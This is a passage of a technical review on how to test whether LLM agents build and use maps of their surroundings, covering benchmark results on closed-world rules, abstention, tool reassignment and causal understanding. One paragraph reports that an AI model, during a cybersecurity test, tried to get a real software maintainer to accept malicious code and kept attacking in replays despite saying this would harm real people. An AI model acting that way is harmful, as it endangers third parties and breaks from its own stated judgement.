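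Telling the models to be careful mostly replaced one error with another. When Min and colleagues told Qwen to answer "unknown" if in doubt, its unjustified "no" answers fell from 26.9% to 13.0%, but its unnecessary "unknown" answers rose from 13.2% to 30.6%. They also had the models write down what the question and the evidence each covered before judging. In 45% to 72% of the incorrect responses, the first error was in the description of the evidence, which is another reason to record in the map what the evidence covers.

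### ClosureBench: following a stated rule

In CROWN-QA, the models often had to work out whether the evidence was complete. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested what happens when the prompt states how to treat missing facts. In one scenario, a service may go into production if it has passed its unit tests and has approval. It has passed the tests, but there is no information about approval. When asked whether the service may go into production, a model should answer "unknown" under the open-world reading and "false" under the closed-world reading. Under local closure, the prompt lists the kinds of fact for which the record is complete, and the answer is "false" only if permission to go into production is one of them.

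The benchmark has 320 scenarios, each in these three versions, for a total of 960 questions. In 192 scenarios, the correct answer changes with the rule. The other 128 are controls in which the facts settle the answer regardless of the rule.

A program that always treats missing facts as false gets all $128 \times 3 = 384$ control questions right. In the remaining scenarios, it also gets the 192 closed-world questions right and half of the 192 local-closure ones. Its overall accuracy is

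$$\frac{384 + 192 + 96}{960} = 70\%.$$

But it fails at least one version of every scenario in which the answer changes, so its score for getting all three versions right is 0%. The same is true of a program that always answers "unknown" when a fact is missing. (Belardinelli and colleagues also report a fixed baseline with 90% overall and 0% on the changing scenarios. This can't be right, because one error in each of the 192 scenarios already limits the overall score to 80%.)

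These are the average results for six models over three runs. "All three right" counts only the 192 changing scenarios. The last two columns show accuracy on their local-closure versions.

| Model | Overall | All three right | Correct answer "false" | Correct answer "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 4.5% | 52.4% |
| Mistral Small | 80.4% | 27.6% | 31.6% | 31.3% |
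| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 49.7% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 62.2% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 57.0% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 100% |

Llama 4 Scout's overall score is barely higher than a program that ignores the rule would get. The two DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium scored well overall, but under local closure they often answered "unknown" when the prompt made the answer "false". This is the opposite of the main error in CROWN-QA, so a tester can't assume that models always err in the same direction and correct for it. Llama 4 Maverick's almost perfect score shows that the questions are clear enough to answer.

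An agent that answers "unknown" too often can end up seeking information it doesn't need. In a variant where the models had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information, every model except Maverick asked for more in 21% to 46% of the cases where it should have denied the request because information was missing. An agent in the flat would make the same mistake if it went back to look for the knife in fridge 1.

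In another variant, the list of complete information changed during a conversation. At first it covered nothing, then everything, and finally only part of the information. Even when that part still covered the question, Llama 4 Scout went back to answering "unknown" 97% of the time, Mistral Small 79%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro only 4%. A model with this weakness might stop treating the list for fridge 1 as complete because the list for another receptacle had gone out of date.

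### Declining to answer

A robot that answers questions about a home has to recognize gaps in what it has seen as well as in a written record. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces AbstainEQA, which combines 1,636 answerable questions from OpenEQA with 1,636 new ones that a robot should decline. Two of its five types of unanswerable question are close to the problem of the knife. One type requires a physical action, such as opening a closed box to find out what is inside. The other contains a false assumption, as when someone asks what the teddy bear on the bed is made of and there is no teddy bear. The remaining types cover ambiguous references, missing information such as a room's exact area, and matters of taste.

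The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined 42.8% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 91.2% for people. It did better on questions that needed an action (60.9%) than on those with a false assumption (39.7%). These models are from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Instructions to decline when necessary had much the same effect as in CROWN-QA. With them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 75.9% of unanswerable questions, up from 28.6%. But it also declined many more answerable ones, so its accuracy in deciding whether to answer hardly changed (60.0% to 59.1%).

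Reasoning doesn't reliably help either. In *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), two models trained to reason declined unanswerable questions 24% less often on average than versions without that training. In CROWN-QA, however, adding step-by-step reasoning to the rule raised all three models' pair scores.

In AbstainEQA, much of the gain from training seems to have come from the wording of the questions rather than the images. After Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on such questions, it was 86.5% accurate in deciding whether to answer or decline. Its accuracy was still 85.9% when they randomized the images, and a simple classifier that used only the words in the question did almost as well. Certain words, such as "who", were strong clues that the robot should decline.

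AbstainEQA has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so balanced accuracy wouldn't have exposed this shortcut. The shortcut arose because Wu and colleagues made questions unanswerable by rewriting them, which left clues in the wording. CROWN-QA keeps the question the same and changes the evidence. A map test can do the same by asking "Is there a knife in the kitchen?" once with a map that records a full search and once with a map that lists drawer 1 as unopened.

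### Asking which places the agent hasn't seen

A tester can also ask directly what the agent hasn't observed. In *Theory of Space*, Zhang and colleagues showed models a plan of the simulated rooms described in the section on location questions. The plan had marked points but no objects, and the models had to select the points they hadn't yet seen.

The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of selected points that really were unseen) with recall (the share of unseen points that the model selected):

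$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

GPT-5.2 scored 64.5% in the text version and 53.7% in the vision version. Gemini 3 Pro scored 79.2% and 70.2%.

These F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because a model can score well by selecting every point, much as it can by always answering "no". Selecting every point gives a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the share $u$ of points that are unseen, so the F1 score is $2u/(1+u)$. If half the points are unseen, this strategy scores 67%, higher than both of GPT-5.2's scores. GPT-5.2's 53.7% would beat it only if fewer than about 37% of the points were unseen. A tester should therefore report the score for selecting every point alongside the model's.

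In ALFWorld, a short program could compare the receptacles named in the opening message with those whose contents the agent saw listed, and list the rest on the map as unsearched. The agent then wouldn't have to rely on its own sense of what it has missed.

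## Task questions, and whether the agent acts on its map

Suppose a task question about the flat asks where the agent should go first to heat mug 1. The answer is countertop 1, because the agent has to pick up the mug before it can use the microwave. To get this right, the reader needs a map that puts the mug on the countertop and a plan in which fetching comes before heating. A task question therefore tests the map and the planning together, and a mistake in either can spoil the answer:

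| Map | Answer | Example from the flat |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | To put the apple on the desk, the reader finds apple 1 listed under fridge 1 and answers "fridge 1". |
| right | wrong | To heat the mug, the reader answers "microwave 1", although the map has the mug on countertop 1. |
| wrong | wrong | To cut the apple, the reader answers "fridge 1". The map doesn't list the knife in drawer 1. |
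| wrong | right | To cut the apple, the reader guesses "drawer 1", because kitchen drawers often contain knives. |

A map also counts as wrong if it lacks an entry the question depends on. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, because a score of 75% could come from a good map and a reader that plans badly, or from a poor map and a reader that guesses well.

Some task questions require hardly any planning. Liu and colleagues give the sample question "Which receptacle should the agent visit first to complete the task?" All six types of chore in ALFWorld start with fetching an object. In five of them, the agent then has to heat it, cool it, clean it, examine it under a lamp or simply put it somewhere, and in the sixth it has to move two objects. The right first stop is the receptacle that holds the object, so the reader only has to work out which object the task needs and look up its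 location. The agent also wrote the map with that task in mind, so this object is the most likely to be on it. If the other task questions resemble the sample, high accuracy on them is mostly further evidence that the map records locations correctly.

A tester can make planning matter more by starting from a later point in the task, for example by asking where to go next when the agent is already holding the mug. The tester can also ask for the full list of commands and run it in a copy of the environment. Any plan that works then counts as correct, so the tester doesn't have to list all the working plans in advance.

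### The best step and the best guess

The answer key described earlier comes from a planner that knows the true state, so its correct answer is to go to drawer 1 for the knife, even though the agent never opened that drawer. Task-to-Quiz would make the correct answer "non-answerable" instead. That works for "Where is knife 1?", but an agent that doesn't know where the knife is still has to go somewhere, and opening something new is better than going back to the fridge, which it has already searched.

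The alternative is a key based on what the agent could know. Let $C(x, s)$ be the number of steps the agent needs if it goes to receptacle $x$ first, then continues sensibly, and the environment is in state $s$. The two keys are

$$x_{\text{true}} = \arg\min_x C(x, s^*), \qquad x_{\text{evidence}} = \arg\min_x \sum_s P(s \mid h)\, C(x, s),$$

where $s^*$ is the true state and $P(s \mid h)$ is the probability of state $s$ given the agent's history $h$. The first key is the step that turns out best, and the second is the step that is best on average over everything the agent can't rule out.

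Suppose, leaving the locked drawer aside, there is a 70% chance that the knife is in drawer 1 and a 30% chance that it is in microwave 1. Going to a receptacle and opening it takes two steps. An agent that starts with the drawer needs $0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 4 = 2.6$ steps on average to find the knife, and one that starts with the microwave needs 3.4. The evidence key is therefore drawer 1. This matches the true-state key in the flat, but if the knife were in the microwave, the true-state key would penalize a reader for choosing the drawer, even though that was the better choice on the evidence, and reward one for choosing the microwave.

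The drawback of the evidence key is that the tester has to supply the probabilities. If the tester treats the drawer and the microwave as equally likely, both answers should count. If the tester uses counts from other rooms, the drawer is probably the better answer.

The true-state key is better for measuring whether the map is good enough to lead to the best step, and the evidence key is better for measuring whether the reader decides well with what the agent has learned. Scoring the answers against both takes little extra work, and the questions where the keys differ show where further exploration would have changed the decision.

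### Giving the reader a correct map

The most direct way to isolate planning is to replace the agent's map with an oracle map, which is a correct and complete map taken from the engine. If the reader now answers "drawer 1" to the question about cutting the apple, the error came from the agent's map. If it still answers "fridge 1", the reader can't plan the task even with all the facts. The oracle map should have the same format as the agent's, because otherwise a neater layout could account for part of the improvement.

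Zhang and colleagues ran this test in *Theory of Space*. Their questions are about space rather than chores, such as what the agent would see after a series of moves, so they test reasoning from a map more than planning. With a correct map, both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 95%. In another condition, the models received the observations of a scripted explorer that looked around thoroughly. The three conditions together show roughly where each model lost points:

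| Version | Model | Own exploration | Scripted explorer's observations | Correct map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 90.4% | about 95% |
| Text | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.5% | 86.5% | about 95% |
| Vision | GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 57.1% | about 95% |
| Vision | Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.5% | about 95% |

In the text version, GPT-5.2 gained 18 points from better observations and only about five more from the correct map, so its main weakness was exploration. In the vision version, better observations added 11 points and the correct map added about 38. Most of the loss in the vision version came from turning pictures into a layout. Mistakes in reasoning from the finished layout lowered the score by at most about five points in every case.

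This result may not hold for household tasks, where the reader also has to know, for example, that an agent can hold only one object at a time and must be holding a knife to cut anything. So a tester has to ask the same task questions with the oracle map as with the agent's map.

### Judging an answer by the agent's own map

An oracle map shows how many points better maps would add. To find out whether a particular wrong answer came from the map, the tester can compute the best step on the agent's own map and compare it with the step the agent chose. If they match, the agent planned correctly from wrong information.

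Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did this with maps decoded from a model's activations. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal on grids of 7×7 to 15×15 squares, one move at a time. It received the whole grid as text, so it had nothing to explore and wrote no map. Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder to classify each square from the activations as a wall, open floor, the goal or the agent's own position. The decoder classified roughly 70% of the squares correctly. It located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average but often missed walls.

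On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map, ranging from 37.4% in mazes to 88.4% in fairly open grids. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

The evidence that the model acts on its decoded map is weaker than it looks. Averaged across the results from Arghal and colleagues, about 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the true grid, so the true grid predicted its behaviour better than the decoded map did. They suggest that the decoded maps were blurred and that picking a single square for the goal threw information away. When they accepted any move that suited one of several likely goal positions, the decoded maps matched more moves than the true grid did.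 But allowing more possible goals also makes more moves count as correct.

A wrong move will sometimes be optimal on an irrelevant map by chance, because the model has only four moves and two of them are optimal whenever the goal lies diagonally across open floor. Repeating the calculation with a map decoded from a different grid would show how often this happens.

It is also unclear whether the model used the information that the decoder found. Arghal and colleagues edited the activations as if the agent or the goal had moved. The edits changed the model's choices only when they were made to all layers at once. Editing a single layer, at the points in the text where the decoder had read the map, had no effect.

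The same calculation is easier with a written map, because the tester can give the map's entries to a planner without training a decoder. In the flat, a planner that has only the agent's map sends the agent to countertop 1 to heat the mug, so the answer "microwave 1" is a planning error. The knife question is less clear, because the map contains no knife. Under the closed-world reading, the planner finds no way to cut the apple, while under the open-world reading it sends the agent to a receptacle that might contain a knife. Neither reading leads to fridge 1, so the missing entry explains why the reader couldn't be sure of the right answer, but not why it chose a place the agent had already searched.

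### What happens when the agent loses its map

An agent that answers every task question correctly may still act in ways that don't match its answers. It has only the map when answering questions, but during a task it also receives observations and can fall back on habit or trial and error.

Some models plan well without anything like a map. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained small GPT-2 models on routes through 4×4 grids. One model learned to continue random walks, and others learned to produce shortest paths. The researchers then erased each model's internal record of all past directions at different depths of the network. When they erased it at the eighth of twelve layers or later, the random-walk model still completed loops perfectly, which suggests it had already computed its position. The shortest-path models depended on the directions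 at every depth. One of them found every shortest path in the situation it had trained for, but only 3.6% of the straight routes across a slightly larger grid. These models are tiny, and their maps are internal, but the result shows why success at a task is poor evidence of a map.

With a written map, the simplest check is to take it away. Liu and colleagues did this in ALFWorld with Qwen3 models of three sizes, which kept MAP's general rules throughout. The previous sections gave some of the success rates, and the full set is more informative:

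| What the agent received | 4B model | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| complete map | 71.5% | 78.0% | 84.0% |
| map without affordances | 62.3% | 76.0% | 83.3% |
| map without spatial layout | 56.6% | 74.3% | 80.0% |
| no map | 55.0% | 72.1% | 80.3% |

The 4B model used its map. Compared with having no map, affordances alone raised its success rate by only 1.6 points and the layout alone by 7.3, but both together raised it by 16.5. This makes sense, since knowing that a microwave heats things is little help to an agent that can't find the mug.

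The evidence is much weaker for the 32B model. Its success rates differ by four points at most, and the standard error of a success rate near 80% on 134 games is about 3.5 points. A larger model might ignore the map, or it might use the map when it has one but quickly find the same information during its fifty steps when it doesn't. Removing the map doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

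Removing the map also changes the prompt's length and structure, which can affect a model whatever the content. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026), a study of agents that learn from stored records of earlier tasks, controls for this by deleting a record's content but keeping the text that introduces it. A map test could do the same, or give the agent a map of a different room of similar length and format.

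### Do better maps go with better scores?

Another approach is to leave the maps alone and check whether agents with more accurate ones do better. In *Theory of Space*, Zhang and colleagues computed the correlation between the correctness of a model's map and its score on the spatial questions. It was 0.418 for GPT-5.2 and 0.466 for Gemini 3 Pro in the text version, and 0.570 and 0.645 in the vision version. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in scores that a straight-line relationship with map correctness accounts for, which is between 17% and 42%. (In Task-to-Quiz, by contrast, the model that completed the most tasks had the lowest quiz score, but that comparison was between models.)

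Zhang and colleagues caution that correlation doesn't imply causation. That caution matters here because the models answered the questions from their exploration history and produced the written map separately from the same history. If a model overlooked half a room, both its map and its answers would be worse, even if it never consulted the map. The correlations still support using map correctness to diagnose what a model has failed to learn.

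Zhang and colleagues also had the models write out the map immediately before answering, and scores were slightly lower than when the models answered directly. The researchers call this an externalization gap, meaning that a model's internal picture of the rooms is richer or more accurate than the map it writes down. If they are right, a test of written maps underestimates that internal picture. The drop is also slight evidence that models use a map once they have written it, because errors in an ignored map would not lower scores. But the extra writing might itself have been a distraction.

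### Reassigned tools in ScrambleToolBench

An agent may look up single facts in its record but fail to combine them. Toh and colleagues found this in ScrambleToolBench, where the agent has to learn what 28 tools with random codes do. In one version, they reassigned seven of the codes between tasks, which made part of the agent's knowledge false. The seven tools always swapped codes in a single cycle, so an agent with a good record could find a missing tool without searching at random.

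A cycle of three shows how. Suppose the agent has learned that code A reads files, B lists files and C checks the network. After the change, it needs to read a file:

1. It calls A and gets the result of a network check. According to its record, that tool used to be at C.
2. It calls C and gets a list of files. That tool used to be at B.
3. It calls B and gets the contents of the file.

The agent can find a moved tool without knowing that the codes form a cycle, by repeatedly trying the code where the tool it has just found used to be. With seven codes, this takes six extra calls. The average is 4.25 extra calls per task, because sometimes none of the four tools that a task requires has moved. Finding one moved tool by trying codes at random takes about 14.

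In the last four of the five tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 24 actions beyond the five that each task requires, and Claude Sonnet 5 used about 32. These figures are 5.6 and 7.5 times the 4.25 calls needed to follow the record, but they overstate the effect of changing the codes because the models also used more than five actions when the codes stayed the same. The difference between the two versions is about 19 actions for Gemini and 21 for Claude, which is still more than four times the 4.25 calls.

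Toh and colleagues also checked whether, within three actions of discovering a change, the models called the code that the record pointed to. Gemini did so in 11.0% of cases, compared with 10.8% expected from choosing at random among the codes it knew. Claude did so in 14.1%, slightly but significantly above its chance level of 10.6%. Giving Gemini a written memory of what each tool did reduced its repeated calls but raised its rate of calling the indicated code only to 12.8%, which wasn't significantly above chance.

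The models did use what they had learned in simpler ways. When the codes stayed the same, Gemini went from about 16 actions on the second task to six on the fifth. Both models also eventually coped with the changes. Gemini completed 90% of its episodes and Claude completed all of them, so a tester who looked only at task success would have missed the problem.

The paper's subtitle, *Agents Search Exhaustively Even When Their Own Map Points to the Next Step*, is a little too strong. Neither model had successfully used all 28 tools before the first change, so its record had gaps where the chain could break. The figure of 4.25 calls assumes a complete and current record. The models also used some of the extra actions to discover tools they hadn't tried yet.

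Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, showed a related gap between its answers and its actions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that during a cybersecurity test, the model tried to get a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. When the institute replayed the test in simulation, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

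### Planting a false entry

A more precise way to test whether an agent acts on its map is to change one entry and watch what the agent does. In the flat, the tester could change apple 1's location on the map from fridge 1 to drawer 2, leave the apple itself in the fridge, and ask the agent to put it on the desk. An agent that relies on the map will go to drawer 2, while one that ignores the map will probably try the fridge.

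The false location should be one that common sense wouldn't suggest, and the tester needs comparison runs in which the map has no entry for the apple. If 70 of 100 runs start at drawer 2 with the false entry and 5 of 100 without it, the entry changed the first move in about 65 runs. In MAP, the agent acts from the map, the general rules and the history of its current attempt, so it has no reason to doubt the entry until it gets to drawer 2, and going there isn't a mistake.

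No published study seems to have done this with a map that an agent wrote while exploring, but several have done so with other kinds of text. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* comes closest, since it alters agents' stored experience to test whether their behaviour depends on it. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces a step in an agent's reasoning with one that contradicts it, reruns the agent from that point and checks whether the answer changes.

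*Breaking the Chain* (2026) offers the most useful template. It has models write an intermediate structure, such as a grading rubric or a checklist, and then give a decision. It uses only tasks where a fixed rule computes the decision from the structure, so every edit to the structure has exactly one correct resulting decision. For a map, a planner can serve as this rule. The study also corrects structures that the model got wrong and checks whether the decision improves. In the flat, a tester could add only the missing line about knife 1 and see whether the agent then goes to drawer 1. This would show the effect of a single entry, whereas an oracle map changes everything at once.

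The agent's response to discovering the error matters as much as its first move. In one ScrambleToolBench episode, Qwen 3.6 27B had learned which code searched for files. After that code changed, calls to the old code returned nothing useful, but the model kept using it with different file names, reasoning that the name might end in a number. A written memory reduced Qwen's calls to outdated codes from 3.7 to 2.1 per task but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 2.4 to 2.8.

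A tester can also make an entry false by moving the object instead of editing the map, as Liu and colleagues did in an experiment covered in the next section. Zhang and colleagues moved or turned four of the twelve objects after the first exploration and let the models look around again. In the text version, both models identified over 97% of the changes. In the vision version, GPT-5.2 identified 68.0% of the changes in position but only 14.3% of those in facing direction. It kept the old direction in its map for 68.9% of the turned objects, which Zhang and colleagues call belief inertia. However, these errors may come from poor perception instead, because GPT-5.2 did no better than guessing at facing directions even before anything changed. The position errors in its updated map are better evidence of inertia, because they leaned towards the objects' old places. Their inertia score was 34.7%,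 compared with 12.5% in the text version, and a model without this bias would be expected to score about zero.

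## Does high accuracy show causal understanding?

Liu and colleagues used their quiz to help answer whether mapping gives agents "genuine causal understanding of the environment". They treat its high accuracy as part of the evidence that it does. The rest comes from two other experiments, in which they moved objects during a task and had an agent play games with unknown rules. They don't spell out how the quiz supports the conclusion, but the argument seems to be this:

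1. The reader answers the questions correctly.
2. The reader gets the answers from the map.
3. The map records what happened when the agent acted.
4. A record of what happened when the agent acted is knowledge of interventions, meaning knowledge of what changes when somebody deliberately changes one thing.
5. So the agent understands causes in its environment.

The answers are probably correct, although the published chart doesn't give numerical values. It is less clear that they come from the map, because there is no baseline for answering the questions without it, and a model could guess from common sense that a fridge opens. But common sense can't tell a model which of fourteen receptacles holds cup 2, and the smallest model completed far fewer chores without its map. So the map probably supplies a good part of the answers, and more for locations than for affordances.

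Most entries in a map don't record the effect of an action. In the flat with two unopened containers, the agent saw mug 1 when it reached the countertop. Walking there changed what the agent could see but didn't move the mug, and a photograph of the kitchen would have supported the same answer. Only two entries, that fridge 1 opens and that drawer 2 is locked, come from attempts to change something. An agent has to find a mug before it can heat it, but knowing where the mug is doesn't require knowing what heats it. The claim that the agent understands causes therefore rests mostly on the affordance questions, and on task questions that need a plan as well as a location.

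### Seeing, doing and imagining

Liu and colleagues take the idea of an intervention from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he sorts questions into three levels and states that answering a question takes information from its own level or a higher one. The examples below add a blind to the flat's bedroom:

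| Level | Activity | Notation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | seeing | $P(y \mid x)$ | If the blind is closed, is the lamp likely to be on? |
| Intervention | doing | $P(y \mid do(x))$ | If the agent closes the blind, will the lamp come on? |
| Counterfactual | imagining | $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ | The blind was closed and the lamp was on. Would the lamp have been on if the blind had been open? |

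Here $do(x)$ means setting $x$ directly, regardless of what would normally determine it. In the last row, $y_x$ is the result that would have occurred under $x$, given that $x'$ and $y'$ actually happened.

Suppose it is dark half the time, and an observer finds that the blind is closed and the lamp is on whenever it is dark, and never otherwise. In one version of the flat, a resident closes the blind at dusk and a switch in the blind turns on the lamp. In another, the resident closes the blind and turns on the lamp separately. The observer sees the same thing in both, so $P(\text{on} \mid \text{closed}) = 1$ in both. If an agent closes the blind at a random time, however, the two versions differ:

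$$P(\text{on} \mid do(\text{closed})) = 1 \quad\text{or}\quad P(\text{on} \mid do(\text{closed})) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

No amount of watching tells the observer which version is right, but closing the blind a few times in daylight does.

Interventions can leave counterfactual questions open in the same way. Suppose the lamp has two buttons. In one version, the power is off at random half the time, and both buttons work whenever it is on. In another, a hidden switch connects only one button, chosen at random before each press. An agent that can press only one button before the hidden state changes will find that each button works half the time in either version. If it presses the left button and the lamp lights, the right button would also have worked in the version with the power cuts, but not in the version with the hidden switch.

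Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that such gaps exist in almost all causal models, meaning that data from one level don't determine the answers at the levels above. As *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) states the theorem, the exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random would have zero probability of being one. The gap can also be large. According to *The Causal Description Gap* (2026), even in simple models with $n$ yes/no variables, the extra information needed for a higher level can grow in proportion to $n^2$, roughly as fast as the number of pairs of variables.

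The theorem doesn't show that lower levels fail to determine higher ones in ALFWorld, because ALFWorld was designed by people, not drawn at random. It also applies only to someone who has nothing but data. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that anyone who knows the mechanisms can answer questions at every level by running them. The tester can do this because the engine contains the rules, whereas the agent has to work them out from what it sees.

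### Do step-by-step agents only observe?

Liu and colleagues use this theory to explain why ReAct agents, which explore only while working on a task, are inefficient. They argue that such an agent is limited to $P(a_t \mid o_t)$, the probability of an action given an observation. Observational data can't yield $P(o_{t+1} \mid do(a_t))$, which describes how the environment responds to an action. An agent that explores first does learn this, so in their view it learns causes and not just correlations.

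$P(a_t \mid o_t)$ describes how an agent chooses its actions, not what kind of data it has, so it seems to be a mistake to call a ReAct agent purely observational on that basis. A ReAct agent that tries to open drawer 2 and reads that it is locked has performed the same experiment as MAP's scout and received the same result. Liu and colleagues' formula for the ReAct agent also conditions each action on all its earlier actions and their results. Their formula for an agent with a map only adds the map, so if the first formula made an agent purely observational, the second would too.

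In the literature on causality, Bareinboim and colleagues give reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions, as the typical form of machine learning at the intervention level. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives multi-armed bandits as an example at the same level. These are a simple case in which a program repeatedly chooses among a few options and observes the reward from each choice.

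A better argument for exploring first is that it produces more varied interventions, and produces them earlier. An agent fetching a mug has no reason to try the safe, and at its first step it hasn't tried anything. MAP's higher success rates fit this explanation. But if it is right, the agents differ only in degree, since both intervene. The label "observational" better fits a model trained on logs of an expert's actions, because the expert may have had reasons that aren't in the logs.

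An agent's own actions can also mislead it. If the engine lists the valid commands and the agent tries only those, every attempt to open something succeeds, so the map will suggest that everything opens. To find out what a lock does, the agent has to try at least one command that fails.

### A lookup table and a rule

A record such as "fridge 1 opened" gives the result of one intervention in one state. Understanding a cause should include knowing what would happen in other states, which a quiz about recorded results doesn't test.

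Suppose one key fits the locks on all four containers in the flat. The agent opens fridge 1, fails to open drawer 2, then unlocks drawer 2 with the key and opens it. Two programs then answer questions about what happens when the agent tries to open a closed container. One is a lookup table that holds these three results and answers "opens", the more common result, for any other case. The other uses the single rule that a closed container opens if and only if it is unlocked.

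| Container | State | Tried? | Correct answer | Lookup table | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fridge 1 | unlocked | yes | opens | opens ✓ | opens ✓ |
| drawer 2 | locked | yes | stays shut | stays shut ✓ | stays shut ✓ |
| drawer 2 | unlocked | yes | opens | opens ✓ | opens ✓ |
| fridge 1 | locked | no | stays shut | opens ✗ | stays shut ✓ |
| drawer 1 | unlocked | no | opens | opens ✓ | opens ✓ |
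| drawer 1 | locked | no | stays shut | opens ✗ | stays shut ✓ |
| microwave 1 | unlocked | no | opens | opens ✓ | opens ✓ |
| microwave 1 | locked | no | stays shut | opens ✗ | stays shut ✓ |

Both programs score 100% on the cases the agent tried. On the five it didn't try, the rule gets all of them right and the table gets two. Because both programs are right on those two, testing an untried action isn't enough to tell them apart. The tester has to pick cases where their predictions differ.

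The three results fit more than one rule. They are also consistent with "A container opens if it is in the kitchen or if the agent has unlocked it", which wrongly predicts that a locked fridge will open. A language model would probably get all eight cases right from prior knowledge of locks, without having learned anything in the flat. Testing whether the agent learned a rule there requires an unfamiliar one, such as containers that open only while the lamp is on.

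A rule is also far more compact than a table. If the result depends on ten yes/no conditions, a complete table needs $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ entries for each container, and an agent with ten steps can fill in at most ten of them.

### Valid routes and an incoherent street map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give an extreme example of high accuracy without any information about the state. In a variant of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column has space. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random, without using the state of the board, makes a legal next move in more than 99% of positions.

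The main experiment used small language models trained from scratch on routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a series of directions such as north or south-east. One model learned from shortest paths, another from slightly altered shortest paths and a third from random walks. For new pairs of places, 96% to 99% of the models' routes were valid, and the shortest-path model found the shortest route 97% of the time.

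Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models treated different routes to the same intersection as equivalent. If two such routes have the same destination, any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. The random-walk model scored 0.50 out of 1 on this test and the shortest-path model scored 0.10. When they drew a street map from the random-walk model's routes, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions or would have needed flyovers.

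The weakness also appeared in tests with detours. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the shortest-path model's turns with the legal turn it considered least likely, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. With 10% of the turns replaced, the share fell to 6%. The random-walk model was much more robust and still produced valid routes 51% of the time with 75% of its turns replaced.

A later study partly revises this account. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a highly accurate map of Manhattan in the random-walk model's activations. They could read off the current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. The model also used this information to choose its turns. In 200 test scenes, they edited the activations as if the taxi were at a different intersection next to its destination, and the model's next turn was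 right for the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% for random edits of the same kind.

On this account, the model made illegal turns because it lost track of its position on a good map. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, and the signal for the current intersection can become weak enough for another's to override it. This happened mostly on long routes when the destination was still far away, a situation that was rare in training. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

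The original conclusion still holds for the other two models, though. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the one trained on altered shortest paths. All three models produced nearly perfect routes, but only one had an accurate map, and the routes alone didn't show which one. A written map is easier to inspect than activations, but correct quiz answers similarly don't show whether they come from a general rule or from separate facts.

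The three models differed in their training data. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that a model learns the structure of its world only as far as is needed to fit the data, and that random walks reach places that sensible routes never do. They also describe a follow-up by Vafa's group in which models learned to predict planets' orbits accurately but did not learn a force law that carried over to new problems. They distinguish a weak sense of "world model", in which the state can be decoded, from a strong one, in which the model must also be coherent, influence behaviour and generalize to new situations. MAP's quiz tests something close to the weak sense, whereas "causal understanding" suggests the strong one.

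### Moving an object during the task

Liu and colleagues also tested agents in a changing environment by moving the target object at a random step during an ALFWorld chore. They compared the small model Qwen3-4B-Thinking with two versions that they had trained further. They trained ACT-4B on about 2,000 runs in which an expert simply did the task, and MAP-4B on about 2,000 in which a stronger model explored first.

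| Model | Success, nothing moved | Success, object moved | Drop in points | Went to another place after the move | Steps after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.5% | 45.6% | 12.9 | 62.8% | 11.2 |
| ACT-4B | 78.2% | 64.8% | 13.4 | 69.0% | 13.0 |
| MAP-4B | 87.1% | 79.5% | 7.6 | 80.9% | 7.3 |

(The paper gives the first drop as 13.3 points, but the two success rates differ by 12.9. It also states that the untrained model lost the most. That is true only relative to its starting point, as it lost 22% of its successes, ACT-4B 17% and MAP-4B 9%.)

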